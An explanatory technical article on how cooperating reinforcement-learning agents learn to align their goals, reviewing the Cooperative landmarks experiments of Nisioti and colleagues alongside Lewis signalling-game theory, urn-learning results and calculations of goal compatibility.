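# Learning to align goals while learning to achieve them in cooperating reinforcement-learning agents

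## The problem of choosing goals together and learning to achieve them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act and learn in the same environment at the same time. A difficulty arises when each agent pursues its own goal and some goals take two agents to achieve. The agents then have to learn both to achieve goals and to settle on compatible ones. No central controller picks the goals, and no agent sees another's goal unless it gets a message about it.

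*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil et al., 2023; first posted in 2022) illustrates the difficulty with doors and keys. Each door has two locks of different colours, and each lock opens only with the key of its own colour. An agent can carry only one key, so opening a door takes two agents. Suppose the first agent's goal is to open the red-green door and the second agent's goal is to open the blue-green door. Together these goals require three different keys, but the agents can carry only two. If the first picks up the red key and the second picks up the green key, each has a key that fits its own door. But the two keys together open only the red-green door, so the first agent succeeds and the second fails.

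The second agent gets no reward, just as it would for picking up a useless key. From its own experience, it can't tell a bad move from a good move made while the other agent was trying to open a different door.

### Policies, rewards and goals

The standard model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process, written $(S, A, T, \rho_0, R)$. Here $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to what happens at each step. The agent acts according to a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

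Agents learn in episodes, each of which runs from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. Over an episode, the agent tries to maximise its return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore pushes agents to achieve their goals quickly as well as reliably.

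An ordinary policy is trained on one reward function, which makes it too rigid for an agent with many tasks. Nisioti and colleagues give the example of a household robot that should turn on the oven when its task is to cook, but not when its task is to make the home safe before its tenant goes away for the weekend. A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, also takes the current goal $g$ as input, so one network can pursue many goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair: a compact code that the policy takes as input, and a function that measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has achieved the goal. For the red-green door, the code might be a short string of numbers, and the function might return 1 when that door opens and 0 otherwise. Only the reward function changes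 from goal to goal, while the world and how it works stay the same.

An agent can achieve an individual goal alone, but it achieves a cooperative goal only if at least one other agent also acts suitably. The other agent may do so because it has the same goal, or because it has a different goal that happens to require the right action. How often separately chosen goals fit together depends on how many goals there are.

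According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), designers specify the goals in advance in most work on goal-conditioned learning. Colas and colleagues use the word autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that set their own goals and generate their own rewards for achieving them. The most ambitious of these agents invent their goals and learn how to encode them, how to judge success, and which goals deserve practice. The simplest pick goals from a fixed list, with the encodings and tests of success already supplied. The agents in the experiments of Nisioti and colleagues are of this simplest kind and draw their goals at random. This gives up much of what makes autotelic agents interesting, but it lets the experimenter test them on every goal. Agents that invent their own goals are hard to evaluate, as Colas and colleagues point out, because the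 experimenter cannot know beforehand what they should be able to do.

### Goals from outside and goals from the agents

When several agents share a world, the model becomes a Markov game. The next state depends on the joint action, that is, on what all the agents do at that step, and each agent typically sees only part of the state. Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues (2018), in *CM3*, defined a version with goals, the multi-goal Markov game, as the tuple

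$$\langle S, \{O^n\}, \{A^n\}, P, R, G, N, \gamma \rangle.$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $O^n$ and $A^n$ are the observations and actions of agent $n$, $P$ gives the transition probabilities, and $G$ is a finite set of goals; $S$ and $\gamma$ have the same meaning as before. In each episode, agent $n$ has one fixed goal $g^n$ that only it knows, and it receives the reward $R(s, \mathbf{a}, g^n)$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action. All agents use the same function $R$, but their rewards differ because their goals do. The task is to find policies that maximise the discounted sum of all agents' rewards. In one example, two cars must swap lanes, and each could easily reach its target if the other were not there.

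Someone outside the game has to assign these goals. Yang and colleagues state that they assume the assignment is known, and they give driving and football as activities where this is natural. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) also train teams on tasks assigned from outside. They encode these tasks as automata, simple machines that track how far a task has progressed.

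Nisioti and colleagues object that an outside assigner bypasses the main question, which is how agents could set their goals by themselves. Their example is a company that buys a team of cleaning robots. The company could list every task in advance and divide it among the robots, but the list may be long and may change in ways nobody foresaw. They would rather leave the robots in the offices for a while to discover what can be done there, including jobs such as moving a heavy table that need more than one robot. They call this the decentralised intrinsically motivated skills acquisition problem, or Dec-IMSAP, and write it as

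$$(\mathcal{N}, S, \{O_n\}, \{A_n\}, T, \{R^g_n\}, \{D_n(G)\}).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents.
- $S$ is the set of possible configurations of the agents and their environment.
- $O_n$ and $A_n$ are what agent $n$ can observe and what it can do.
- $T$ gives the probability of the next state, given the current state and the joint action.
- $R^g_n$ is agent $n$'s own reward function for goal $g$.
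- $D_n(G)$ is the probability distribution from which agent $n$ draws its goal, out of the set $G$ of all goals.

At the start of a training episode, each agent in a Dec-IMSAP draws a goal from its own distribution. It then acts on its goal-conditioned policy and adjusts that policy to raise its own return. The choice of goal and the reward function are internal to each agent, whereas in the multi-goal Markov game of Yang and colleagues they are external. Agents in that game learn to raise the sum of all rewards, so an agent benefits from helping another even when the help doesn't serve its own goal. In a Dec-IMSAP, an agent gains from helping only when the help also serves its own goal. All agents still know the same full set of goals $G$.

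Training here is fully decentralised, meaning each agent learns only from its own observations, actions and rewards, plus any messages it receives. Independent agents are agents that choose their goals separately and learn separately.

Nisioti and colleagues track goal alignment, the share of training episodes in which the agents pursue the same cooperative goal. (This is unrelated to the use of "alignment" for agreement between AI systems and human values.) They offer it as a measure of shared intentionality, a term from theories of human social intelligence for people who attend to the same goal and know that they are doing so. The measure captures whether agents share a goal but not whether they know it, so two agents that unknowingly pick the same goal by chance count as aligned.

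Experimenters can also impose alignment. For 50% alignment, for example, they give both agents the same goal in half of the episodes and let each draw its own in the rest. The imposed level differs slightly from the measured quantity because agents that draw separately sometimes pick the same goal by chance, and the goal the experimenter gives both agents may be an individual one.

### Two meanings of "centralised"

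Papers in this field use "centralised" to describe both how goals are chosen and how agents learn, and the two are easy to confuse.

In central goal selection, an outside process draws one goal at the start of each episode and gives it to all agents, which imposes 100% alignment. Only the goal selection is centralized, and each agent learns its own policy from its own observations and rewards.

Many algorithms train both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The algorithm compares this estimate with what follows and adjusts the actor according to whether the action turned out better or worse than expected. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sets out the basic version with a central critic step by step. The critic takes in the observation histories and actions of all agents, while each actor uses only its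 own agent's history. Amato treats the case in which all agents share one reward. Where their rewards differ, each agent can have its own critic that still takes in everyone's information. The actors don't use the critic to choose actions, so designers can discard it after training, as *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. This is why the approach is usually called centralised training with decentralised execution.

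The two kinds of centralisation can occur separately or together:

| Design | Who picks the goals | What each critic sees during training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, in Nisioti and colleagues | Each agent, separately | Its own agent's information |
| Central goal selection, in Nisioti and colleagues | An outside process, which gives both agents the same goal | Its own agent's information |
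| Central critic, in Nisioti and colleagues | Each agent, separately | The goals, observations and actions of both agents |
| Multi-goal training in Yang and colleagues | An outside process, which may give the agents different goals | The full state and all agents' actions |

A central critic by itself does not change how the agents' goals are chosen. One agent can still draw the red-green door while the other draws the blue-green door. The information that these goals conflict is then available to the critic but not to the policies, and at least one agent still gets no reward.

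### The Cooperative landmarks world

Nisioti and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulated room with two agents and coloured landmarks along the walls. The main version has six landmarks and a smaller one has three. Each agent observes its distance and angle to the walls, the landmarks and the other agent, but does not observe the other agent's goal. To move, it chooses a push (forward, backward or none) and a turn (left, right or none).

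A goal consists of one or two landmarks. Goals with one landmark are individual, and goals with two are cooperative. Each goal is encoded as a row of zeros and ones with one place per landmark. With six landmarks, for example, 100000 means "landmark 1" and 100100 means "landmarks 1 and 4". The program makes the policy goal-conditioned simply by attaching this row to the agent's observations. Six landmarks give 21 goals (6 individual and 15 cooperative), and three landmarks give 6 (3 of each).

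An agent achieves its goal when every landmark in that goal is occupied, no matter by which agent. Suppose one agent has the goal 100000, which includes only landmark 1, and the other has 100100, which includes landmarks 1 and 4. If the first goes to landmark 1 and the second to landmark 4, both succeed. If the second goes to landmark 1 and the first goes to a landmark other than 1 or 4, the first still succeeds but the second fails. Now suppose the goals are 110000 and 001100. Together they include four different landmarks, which two agents cannot occupy at once. An episode is infeasible when an agent cannot expect to achieve its goal, however well it acts, because the other agent is pursuing an incompatible one.

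Each agent receives a reward only for achieving its own goal. The reward is 1 for a cooperative goal and $1/\beta$ for an individual goal, with $\beta = 2$ in the main experiments. Cooperative goals earn more because joint work often brings in more than solitary work, as when hunters who team up can catch a bigger animal. Agents start each episode at random positions. Once an agent receives its reward, its episode ends and it can no longer act, but its body stays in the room. Otherwise, the episode ends after 250 steps with three landmarks or 500 with six.

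The agents draw their goals uniformly at random and learn with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much a single update can change a policy. In the standard set-up, the policy has no memory of earlier steps. Two agents that share the goal 100100 still have to work out who goes to landmark 1 and who goes to landmark 4. They might watch each other and adapt, which is hard without memory, or they might specialise, settling into a fixed division of labour in which each tends to take the same part of a given goal.

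At regular intervals, the experimenters test the agents by giving both the same randomly drawn goal and recording the reward and the time taken. This is a reasonable way to check whether the pair can achieve any goal on the list on request, but it somewhat favours agents trained under central goal selection. They practised exactly this situation, while independent agents rarely met it in training. A low score for independent agents therefore shows that they are poor at achieving shared goals on request, but it is weaker evidence of how well they handle the mixed goals they drew for themselves.

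### What the experiments have to settle

Nisioti and colleagues expected independent agents to do badly on cooperative goals, and they considered two explanations. One is scarcity. If most pairs of goals clash, most episodes are infeasible, and the agents get little useful practice at working together. The other is noise. An agent that cannot see the other's goal cannot tell an infeasible episode from one that it played badly, so it may unlearn correct moves. If noise is the problem, showing each agent the other's goal should be enough. That would do little about scarcity, which would require the agents to change which goals they choose.

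It is unclear whether agents can learn to align their goals without a central coordinator. The obvious method is for one agent to send a signal before the episode starts, but the signals have no meaning at first, and the agents are rewarded only for achieving their goals, not for agreeing on them. Learning to align goals and learning to achieve them therefore depend on each other. If two agents agree on a goal they cannot yet achieve, they get no reward and their agreement is not reinforced. If they have the skill but keep choosing goals that clash, they get little chance to use it. Learning to align goals might therefore delay learning the tasks, which can be tested by comparing these agents with agents that are given matching goals.

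## What calculation and game theory predict

Simple counting shows how often separately chosen goals fit together. Suppose $N$ agents each draw one of $K$ goals, all equally likely. Whatever the first agent draws, each of the others has a $1/K$ chance of drawing the same goal. The probability that all of them match is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^{N-1} = K^{-(N-1)}.$$

In the Cooperative landmarks world, two agents that draw their goals separately have a 1 in 6 chance of drawing the same goal with three landmarks (6 goals) and a 1 in 21 chance with six landmarks (21 goals). With three agents and 21 goals, the chance that all three match would be 1 in 441. Goal alignment is rarer than matching because it counts only cooperative goals. Two agents that draw separately pursue the same cooperative goal in 8.3% of episodes with three landmarks and in 3.4% with six.

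The formula understates larger groups' chances of a match if a goal takes only two agents. With five agents and 21 goals, each agent has an 18% chance of sharing its goal with at least one other. Matches also become more common when agents favour the same goals. If two agents each draw from the same three of the 21 goals half the time, they match in about 10% of episodes instead of 5%.

### Which goals fit together

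Two agents can both succeed without having the same goal. The counts below cover every goal that agent Y might draw when agent X's goal is to have landmarks 1 and 2 occupied. They are calculated from the set of goals that Nisioti and colleagues published, not measured.

| Agent Y's goal | Number with six landmarks | Number with three landmarks | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of X's landmarks, or just one of them | 3 | 3 | Both agents can succeed |
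| One of X's landmarks and one other | 8 | 2 | Only one agent can succeed at a time |
| Neither of X's landmarks | 10 | 1 | X cannot expect to succeed |
| Total | 21 | 6 | |

With three landmarks, Y's goal fits completely half of the time. With six, it does so only 14% of the time.

Overlapping goals are difficult even for skilled agents. Suppose Y's goal is landmarks 1 and 3, so both agents need landmark 1. If each agent goes to one landmark and stays there, X succeeds only if it goes to landmark 2 while Y goes to landmark 1. Y succeeds only if it goes to landmark 3 while X goes to landmark 1. An agent that goes to the shared landmark therefore helps only the other agent, and if both go there, or neither does, both fail.

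X and Y could succeed one after the other, because an agent stops acting once it gets its reward. With X on landmark 1, Y could first go to landmark 2, which would complete X's goal and leave X standing on landmark 1. Y could then move to landmark 3 and complete its own goal, provided a stopped agent still counts as occupying its landmark. But Y cannot see X's goal, so it could find this detour only by luck.

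Leaving such detours aside, suppose X and Y succeed equally often when their goals overlap. With six landmarks, X can then succeed in at most $(3+4)/21$, or one third, of the episodes in which it has a cooperative goal. With three landmarks, the limit is $(3+1)/6$, or two thirds. In general, $L$ landmarks give $L(L+1)/2$ goals, of which 3 fit X's goal completely and $2(L-2)$ overlap with it, so the limit is

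$$\frac{3+(L-2)}{L(L+1)/2}=\frac{2}{L}.$$

Doubling the number of landmarks halves the highest success rate X can reach, however skilled both agents are. This doesn't happen with individual goals. Across all pairs of goals, individual and cooperative, both agents can succeed at the same time in 67% of episodes with three landmarks and 25% with six.

### How much harm noise and scarcity could do

These counts give a rough idea of how much each of the two suspected causes of failure, scarce practice and noisy rewards, could matter.

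Suppose an agent with a cooperative goal has two ways of acting and needs to find out which is better. When the goals fit completely, the better way succeeds 90% of the time and the worse way 50%. (These rates are invented for illustration.) To keep things simple, suppose also that the agent gets nothing when the goals don't fit completely. With six landmarks and separate draws, the goals fit in one episode out of seven, so the agent sees success rates of 12.9% and 7.1%. Those are much harder to tell apart than 90% and 50%. The number of episodes it takes to distinguish two success rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, is roughly proportional to

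$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The table compares the number of episodes that the agent needs in each situation, with matched goals as the baseline.

| Situation | Six landmarks | Three landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents always have the same goal | 1 | 1 |
| Separate draws, and the agent can recognise and ignore episodes that do not fit | 7 | 2 |
| Separate draws, and the agent cannot recognise them | 26 | 5 |

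With six landmarks, scarcity alone makes learning take 7 times as many episodes, and noise multiplies that by nearly 4. Real agents learn with PPO and a critic instead of comparing two success rates, so the exact multiples mean little. But the calculation helps show which experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. Having fewer landmarks reduces both scarcity and noise, so better results in a smaller world would fit either explanation. Showing each agent the other's goal reduces only noise, and Nisioti and colleagues ran that test.

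Some noise would remain even if every episode were feasible. X should go to landmark 2 when Y's goal is landmark 1 alone, and to landmark 1 when Y's goal is landmark 2 alone. If X can't see Y's goal, it learns opposite lessons from these two episodes, and neither helps it settle into a fixed division of labour. The episodes that reward specialisation are those in which both agents have the same cooperative goal, and these are the rarest when goals are drawn separately.

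### Signals without agreed meanings

If scarcity is the main problem, the agents have to change which goals they choose. Nisioti and colleagues let them do this through a goal-coordination game. Before each episode, a leader sends a message about its goal and a follower chooses a goal in response. The messages mean nothing at first. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simpler version of this problem, now called the Lewis signalling game, and philosophers and mathematicians have studied it since.

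In this game, a sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends one of several signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one correct act. If the receiver chooses it, both players get a reward, and otherwise neither does. In the goal-coordination game, the state is the leader's goal, the signal is the leader's message, and the act is the follower's choice of goal.

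Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, analysed the smallest interesting case, with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Their players learn by a very simple form of reinforcement learning, which one can picture with urns of balls. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. A round goes as follows:

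1. Chance picks a state.
2. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that state and sends the signal marked on it.
3. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it.
4. Both players put their balls back. If the act suits the state, each of them also adds another ball with the same mark to the same urn.

Suppose the state in the first round is 2, the sender draws A and the receiver draws act 2. Act 2 suits state 2, so the sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B ball. The next time state 2 comes up, the sender will send A with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. When the receiver sees A, it will likewise choose act 2 with probability 2/3. After a failure, the urns stay the same. The players don't need to know that they are communicating, or even that there is another player.

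Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of successful rounds tends to 1. The players settle on one of the two possible codes, and each code is equally likely. To see why, let $x_{1A}$ be the share of all the sender's balls that are in the urn for state 1 and have the mark A, and define $x_{1B}$, $x_{2A}$ and $x_{2B}$ in the same way. The quantity

$$Q = x_{1A}x_{2B} - x_{1B}x_{2A}$$

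measures how far the players lean towards one code or the other. It is positive if they lean towards "A means 1, B means 2" and negative if they lean towards the reverse. The probability of success in the next round is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{Q^2}{2D},$$

where $D = (x_{1A}+x_{1B})(x_{1A}+x_{2A})(x_{2A}+x_{2B})(x_{1B}+x_{2B})$. At the start $Q$ is zero, so the players do no better than guessing. Random draws soon tip $Q$ to one side, and from then on reinforcement tends to push it further in the same direction. With a perfect code, $Q$ is $1/4$ or $-1/4$ and the probability of success is 1.

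This result concerns the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the two-state game 1,000 times. Most runs had success rates above 99.9% after a million rounds, but three were still below 80%, though they too eventually reached high success rates.

### When two states share a signal

With three or more states, the players can get stuck for good. Barrett gave them as many signals as states and counted how often they failed to find a perfect code within a million rounds:

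| Number of states | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

More rounds hardly help. With four states, 19% of runs still failed after 100 million rounds, although Barrett could do only 100 runs of that length.

The failed runs end in partial pooling, in which two or more states share one signal while another state uses more than one. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) gives an example with three states. The sender sends signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2, and sends signal 2 or signal 3 at random in state 3. The receiver guesses between acts 1 and 2 after signal 1, and chooses act 3 after signal 2 or 3. The players always succeed in state 3 and succeed half of the time in states 1 and 2, for an average success rate of 2/3.

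The obvious improvement is for each signal to stand for the state with the same number. But a player that makes this change alone does worse, as the average rewards show:

| | Receiver keeps its old habits | Receiver gives each signal its own act |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender keeps its old habits** | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **Sender gives each state its own signal** | 1/2 | 1 |

For example, if only the sender changes and sends signal 2 in state 2, the receiver still responds with act 3. The players need to change together, but neither has any experience that would lead it to change first.

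A lucky pair of draws could in principle start a move to the better code, but one of Barrett's failed runs shows how unlikely this becomes. After a million rounds, the sender's urn for one of the two states that shared a signal held 206,214 balls for that signal and one for each of the others. Each of the receiver's urns for those other signals held one ball for the right act and well over 100,000 for the wrong one. The next time that state came up, the chance that both players would draw the right balls was about 6 in 100 billion, and success would have led each to add only one ball.

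Argiento and colleagues had left open whether such imperfect codes could last forever, since the players might only be learning very slowly. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that they can, for any number of states and signals. The expected reward rises on average and settles, though not necessarily at the highest possible level. In a lasting code, one state may have several signals to itself, or one signal may serve several states, but these two flaws cannot occur in the same cluster of linked states and signals. Hu and colleagues showed that every code of this form, flawed or not, has a positive probability of emerging.

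Each separate cluster contributes as much success as a single state with its own signal, so the long-run success rate is the number of clusters divided by the number of states. One shared signal lowers this rate to 2/3 with three states and 7/8 with eight. This fits Barrett's results, in which 54.8% of the eight-state runs ended with success rates between 75% and 87.5%, so most of the failures with eight states were mild.

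Barrett never saw a system settle at a success rate below 50% and conjectured that none would if there were at least as many signals as states. The theorem of Hu and colleagues implies that lower rates are possible. With eight states and eight signals, the agents could come to use one signal for seven of the states and the other seven signals for the eighth state, which would give a success rate of 25%. This outcome may be too rare to ever appear in a simulation.

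The trend in Barrett's figures suggests that simple reinforcement would seldom produce a perfect code with 21 messages for the 21 goals of the six-landmark world. But each flaw lowers alignment less as the number of goals grows. If two goals shared a message and the other 19 had their own, the agents would still align in about 95% of episodes.

Barrett also found that failure is much more common when some states occur more often than others. With three states at probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the players found a perfect code in 69% of runs. At 60%, 20% and 20%, they did so in only 12%, and at 80%, 10% and 10%, in none. In the last case, the receiver can succeed 80% of the time by ignoring the signals and always choosing the act for the common state. Simulations by Argiento and colleagues suggest that unequal frequencies can cause such failures even with two states. The leader in the goal-coordination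 game draws its goals uniformly, which avoids this problem.

### Spare signals and forgetting

Spare signals make partial pooling less likely. In 200 runs of each design, Barrett found the following failure rates:

| | No spare signals | One spare | Two spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | 12.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Four states | 18.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

With no spare signals, a state that takes two signals leaves too few for the rest. A spare signal gives a state without its own signal another chance to get one, though it also leads to some synonyms. Spare signals do not guarantee success, because the theorem of Hu and colleagues also covers games that have them. With three states and five signals, two states could still share one signal while the third took the other four. None of the 200 runs failed, which means that this outcome is rare, but it is still possible.

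Beyond a certain point, having more signals also slows learning. *How signaling conventions are established* (2021) compares groups of players with 2, 3, 4, 8 or 20 signals for two states. The groups with four signals learned fastest in the short and medium run. Nisioti and colleagues gave their agents 30 messages for 21 goals, after finding that agents with only 21 messages could reach a deadlock.

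Another remedy is to let the players forget. In the urn model, balls never leave an urn, so early accidents keep their influence. Barrett tried removing a ball after each failure. With four states, this raised the share of successful runs from 78.1% to 99.2%. With eight states, the best version added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure, which raised the share of runs in the top band from 40.6% to 88.8%. But adding only one ball after a success and removing one after a failure lowered it to 18.5%. Failures are so common early in the eight-state game that the penalties erase what the players learn from their successes. Agents that haven't yet learned to achieve their goals would also fail often, so heavy penalties might harm them in the same way.

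Barrett and Zollman tested a rule that is closer to the one in the goal-coordination game. Each player keeps a weight $q_i$ for each option $i$. After trying an option and getting reward $r$, the player updates its weight and then chooses among its options with probabilities $p_i$:

$$q_i \leftarrow (1-\delta)q_i + \delta r, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda q_j}}.$$

The number $\delta$ controls how quickly a player forgets old rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly it prefers the option with the highest weight. With three states and $\delta = 0.1$, no runs reached a near-perfect code at $\lambda = 5$, because the players kept choosing too randomly. At $\lambda = 10$, 97.6% of runs did, and at $\lambda = 25$, 99.9% did.

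The agents of Nisioti and colleagues use a table with an entry for each pair of goal and message. After each batch of episodes, they move an entry a tenth of the way towards the average reward for that pair, and they choose with the same formula at $\lambda = 30$. This update rate worked well for Barrett and Zollman, but they tested no $\lambda$ above 25. Barrett and Zollman also start all weights at 1 and give a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure, so a failed option drops below the untried ones. Nisioti and colleagues start all entries at 0, so a pairing that has only failed stays at 0, the same as an untried one. This keeps the agents from abandoning correct pairings while they are still unskilled, but it also gives them no reason to avoid bad ones.

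Some learning rules can be relied on to find a perfect code in the standard game. One is win-stay/lose-randomise, in which a player repeats whatever worked last time and picks at random after a failure. Barrett and Zollman proved that this rule reaches perfect signalling with a probability that tends to 1, for any number of states, as long as there are equally many signals and acts. It works even when some states are much rarer than others. But a single mistake in carrying out an act can make the players drop a correct code, and agents that are still learning to reach the landmarks make such mistakes routinely.

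Catteeuw and Manderick (2014) proposed a rule that ignores failures and keeps repeating whatever has succeeded once. They proved that it always leads to optimal communication in Lewis signalling games, and predicted that it takes about $N^3$ rounds with $N$ equally likely states, or about 9,300 rounds for 21 states. They also showed that several ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can imitate this rule and cope with errors. However, the rule depends on success reliably indicating that the receiver understood the signal, which is not the case in the landmarks world.

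### Where the theorems stop

The theorems of Argiento and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues assume that both players get a reward whenever the act matches the state, and get nothing otherwise. In the landmarks world, agents can also get rewards when their goals differ. The table shows what fully skilled agents could earn, before discounting, when an individual goal is worth half as much as a cooperative one:

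| Leader's goal | Follower's goal | Leader's reward | Follower's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks 1 and 2 | Landmarks 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Landmarks 1 and 2 | Landmark 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Landmarks 1 and 2 | Landmark 3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Landmarks 1 and 2 | Landmarks 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Landmark 1 | Landmark 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Landmark 1 | Landmarks 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

A follower that chooses an individual goal gets its reward no matter what the message meant. If it used Catteeuw and Manderick's rule, it might succeed once with landmark 3 and then never try anything else in response to that message. When the leader's goal is individual, the follower does better by choosing a cooperative goal that includes the leader's landmark than by copying the leader. These rewards therefore don't favour perfect goal matching, even for agents that understand every message.

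The agents also change roles from episode to episode and use the same table for sending and receiving, whereas the theorems give each player a fixed role. More importantly, the agents are still learning how to achieve their goals. Suppose a message correctly identifies the leader's cooperative goal with probability $m$, and a pair with that goal in common achieves it with probability $s$. If the follower adopts the goal, its expected reward is roughly $ms$, ignoring the times when it gets lucky with a mismatched goal. If it chooses an individual goal that it can reliably achieve, it gets $1/\beta$. Adopting the leader's goal is the better choice only if

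$$ms > \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, as in the main experiments, if a pair achieves 60% of its shared goals, cooperation is worthwhile for the follower only when messages are right more than 83% of the time. If the pair achieves fewer than half, even perfect messages don't make cooperation worthwhile. The agents then practice cooperating less, which keeps $s$ low. A larger $\beta$ makes the condition easier to meet.

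Before the messages mean anything, a skilled follower with a cooperative goal can expect at most about $2/L$ in a world with $L$ landmarks. With three landmarks that is 2/3, more than the 1/2 it would get from an individual goal, but with six it is only 1/3. Followers in the six-landmark world therefore have a reason to fall back on individual goals early in training, when the agents need joint practice to give the messages meaning.

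The agents are also unlikely to master all the goals at once. A goal they master early will earn rewards while others earn none, so its message will get more reinforcement even though the leader draws all goals equally often. This resembles the signalling game with unequal states, in which Barrett's players often failed to develop a signal for each state. The imbalance might fade as the agents master the remaining goals, or the early messages might by then be too well established to change. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that the reward for a match stays the same.

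## Experiments that set the level of goal alignment by hand

Imposing goal alignment on agents is the most direct way to measure how much it helps them. Nisioti and colleagues trained pairs of agents in the six-landmark world, giving both agents the same goal in 0%, 50% or 100% of the training episodes and letting each draw its goal independently in the rest. The agents exchanged no messages.

All three groups use PPO with the same settings, and the agents update their policies after every 60,000 steps of experience. Nisioti and colleagues found that this batch size mattered more than any other setting, and they chose it by testing values on agents with centrally selected goals. Agents with noisier rewards might have done better with a larger batch, which averages over more episodes, so the comparison may slightly favour the 100% group.

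They trained 20 pairs at each level, using a different random seed for each pair, and plotted the interquartile mean. This drops the five best and five worst runs and averages the other ten, so a few runs that failed badly would not affect it.

The length of training is unclear. Nisioti and colleagues give the final scores at 426 million steps, but their plots for six landmarks end near 60 million. An error in the exponent would explain the mismatch, since 42.6 million steps would fit the plots. Hamon, one of the study's joint first authors, repeats the scores in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence*, but leaves out the number of steps.

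### Half alignment closes most of the gap

The table shows the scores at the end of training, when the experimenters test each pair by giving both agents the same goal. The middle column is calculated from the design.

| Imposed alignment | Training episodes in which both agents have the same goal | Evaluation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent agents) | 4.8% | 0.8277 ± 0.0436 |
| 50% | 52.4% | 0.9133 ± 0.0027 |
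| 100% (central goal selection) | 100% | 0.9166 |

Independent agents do worst, and their results vary the most from run to run. Imposing the same goal in half of the episodes raises the score by 0.0856, which is 96% of the gap between independent agents and central goal selection. Imposing it in the other half as well adds only 0.0033.

The experimenters set the level of alignment themselves and kept the learning algorithm the same, so sharing goals in training caused these differences. But giving two agents the same goal gives them more joint practice, leaves fewer of their good moves unrewarded, and makes their training more like the test. The comparison does not show how much each of these changes contributed.

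Raising alignment from 0% to 50% gives a pair of agents about 11 times as much joint practice on each cooperative goal, while going from 50% to 100% only about doubles it. If training lasted 42.6 million steps and every episode ran to its limit of 500, independent agents (0% alignment) would share a given cooperative goal in about 190 episodes, compared with about 2,100 at 50% alignment and 4,100 at 100%. Real episodes are often shorter, so the true counts are higher.

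The rough calculation in the previous section supports this. At 50% alignment, an agent with a cooperative goal has a partner with a fully compatible goal in 57% of episodes. Learning then takes about 4 times as many episodes as with matched goals, compared with 26 times for independent agents. Agents at 50% should therefore learn more slowly than agents at 100% but eventually perform almost as well.

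The time that pairs take to achieve their goals is consistent with these results. Independent agents take much longer than the others in the tests. The 50% group is also still slower than the 100% group at the end of training, although the two have nearly the same reward. The reward doesn't reflect this difference because a pair gets the same evaluation reward for a quick success as for a slow one. *Intrinsically-Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Masquil, Nisioti and Hamon, 2022), an earlier version of the study, ran five trials per level and ended training at 30 million steps. In that version, the 50% group was between the other two in both reward and speed.

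The 50% group spends nearly half of its training on mismatched goals and still does almost as well as the 100% group, so a pair can do well in the test without training only on shared goals. The 100% group never trains on separately drawn goals and might do worse on them than the other groups. One of its agents might go to its usual landmark and wait for a partner that has no reason to come. Testing every group on both shared and separately drawn goals would show whether the 100% group has this weakness.

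### A reward scale that does not add up

The rewards in the table are higher than they should be able to get. If the test goals are drawn evenly from the 6 individual goals, worth 1/2 each, and the 15 cooperative goals, worth 1 each, a pair that achieves every goal averages

$$\frac{6 \times \frac{1}{2} + 15 \times 1}{21} = \frac{18}{21} \approx 0.857.$$

The scores at 50% and 100% alignment are both above this limit, as is the score of the agents that learn to signal.

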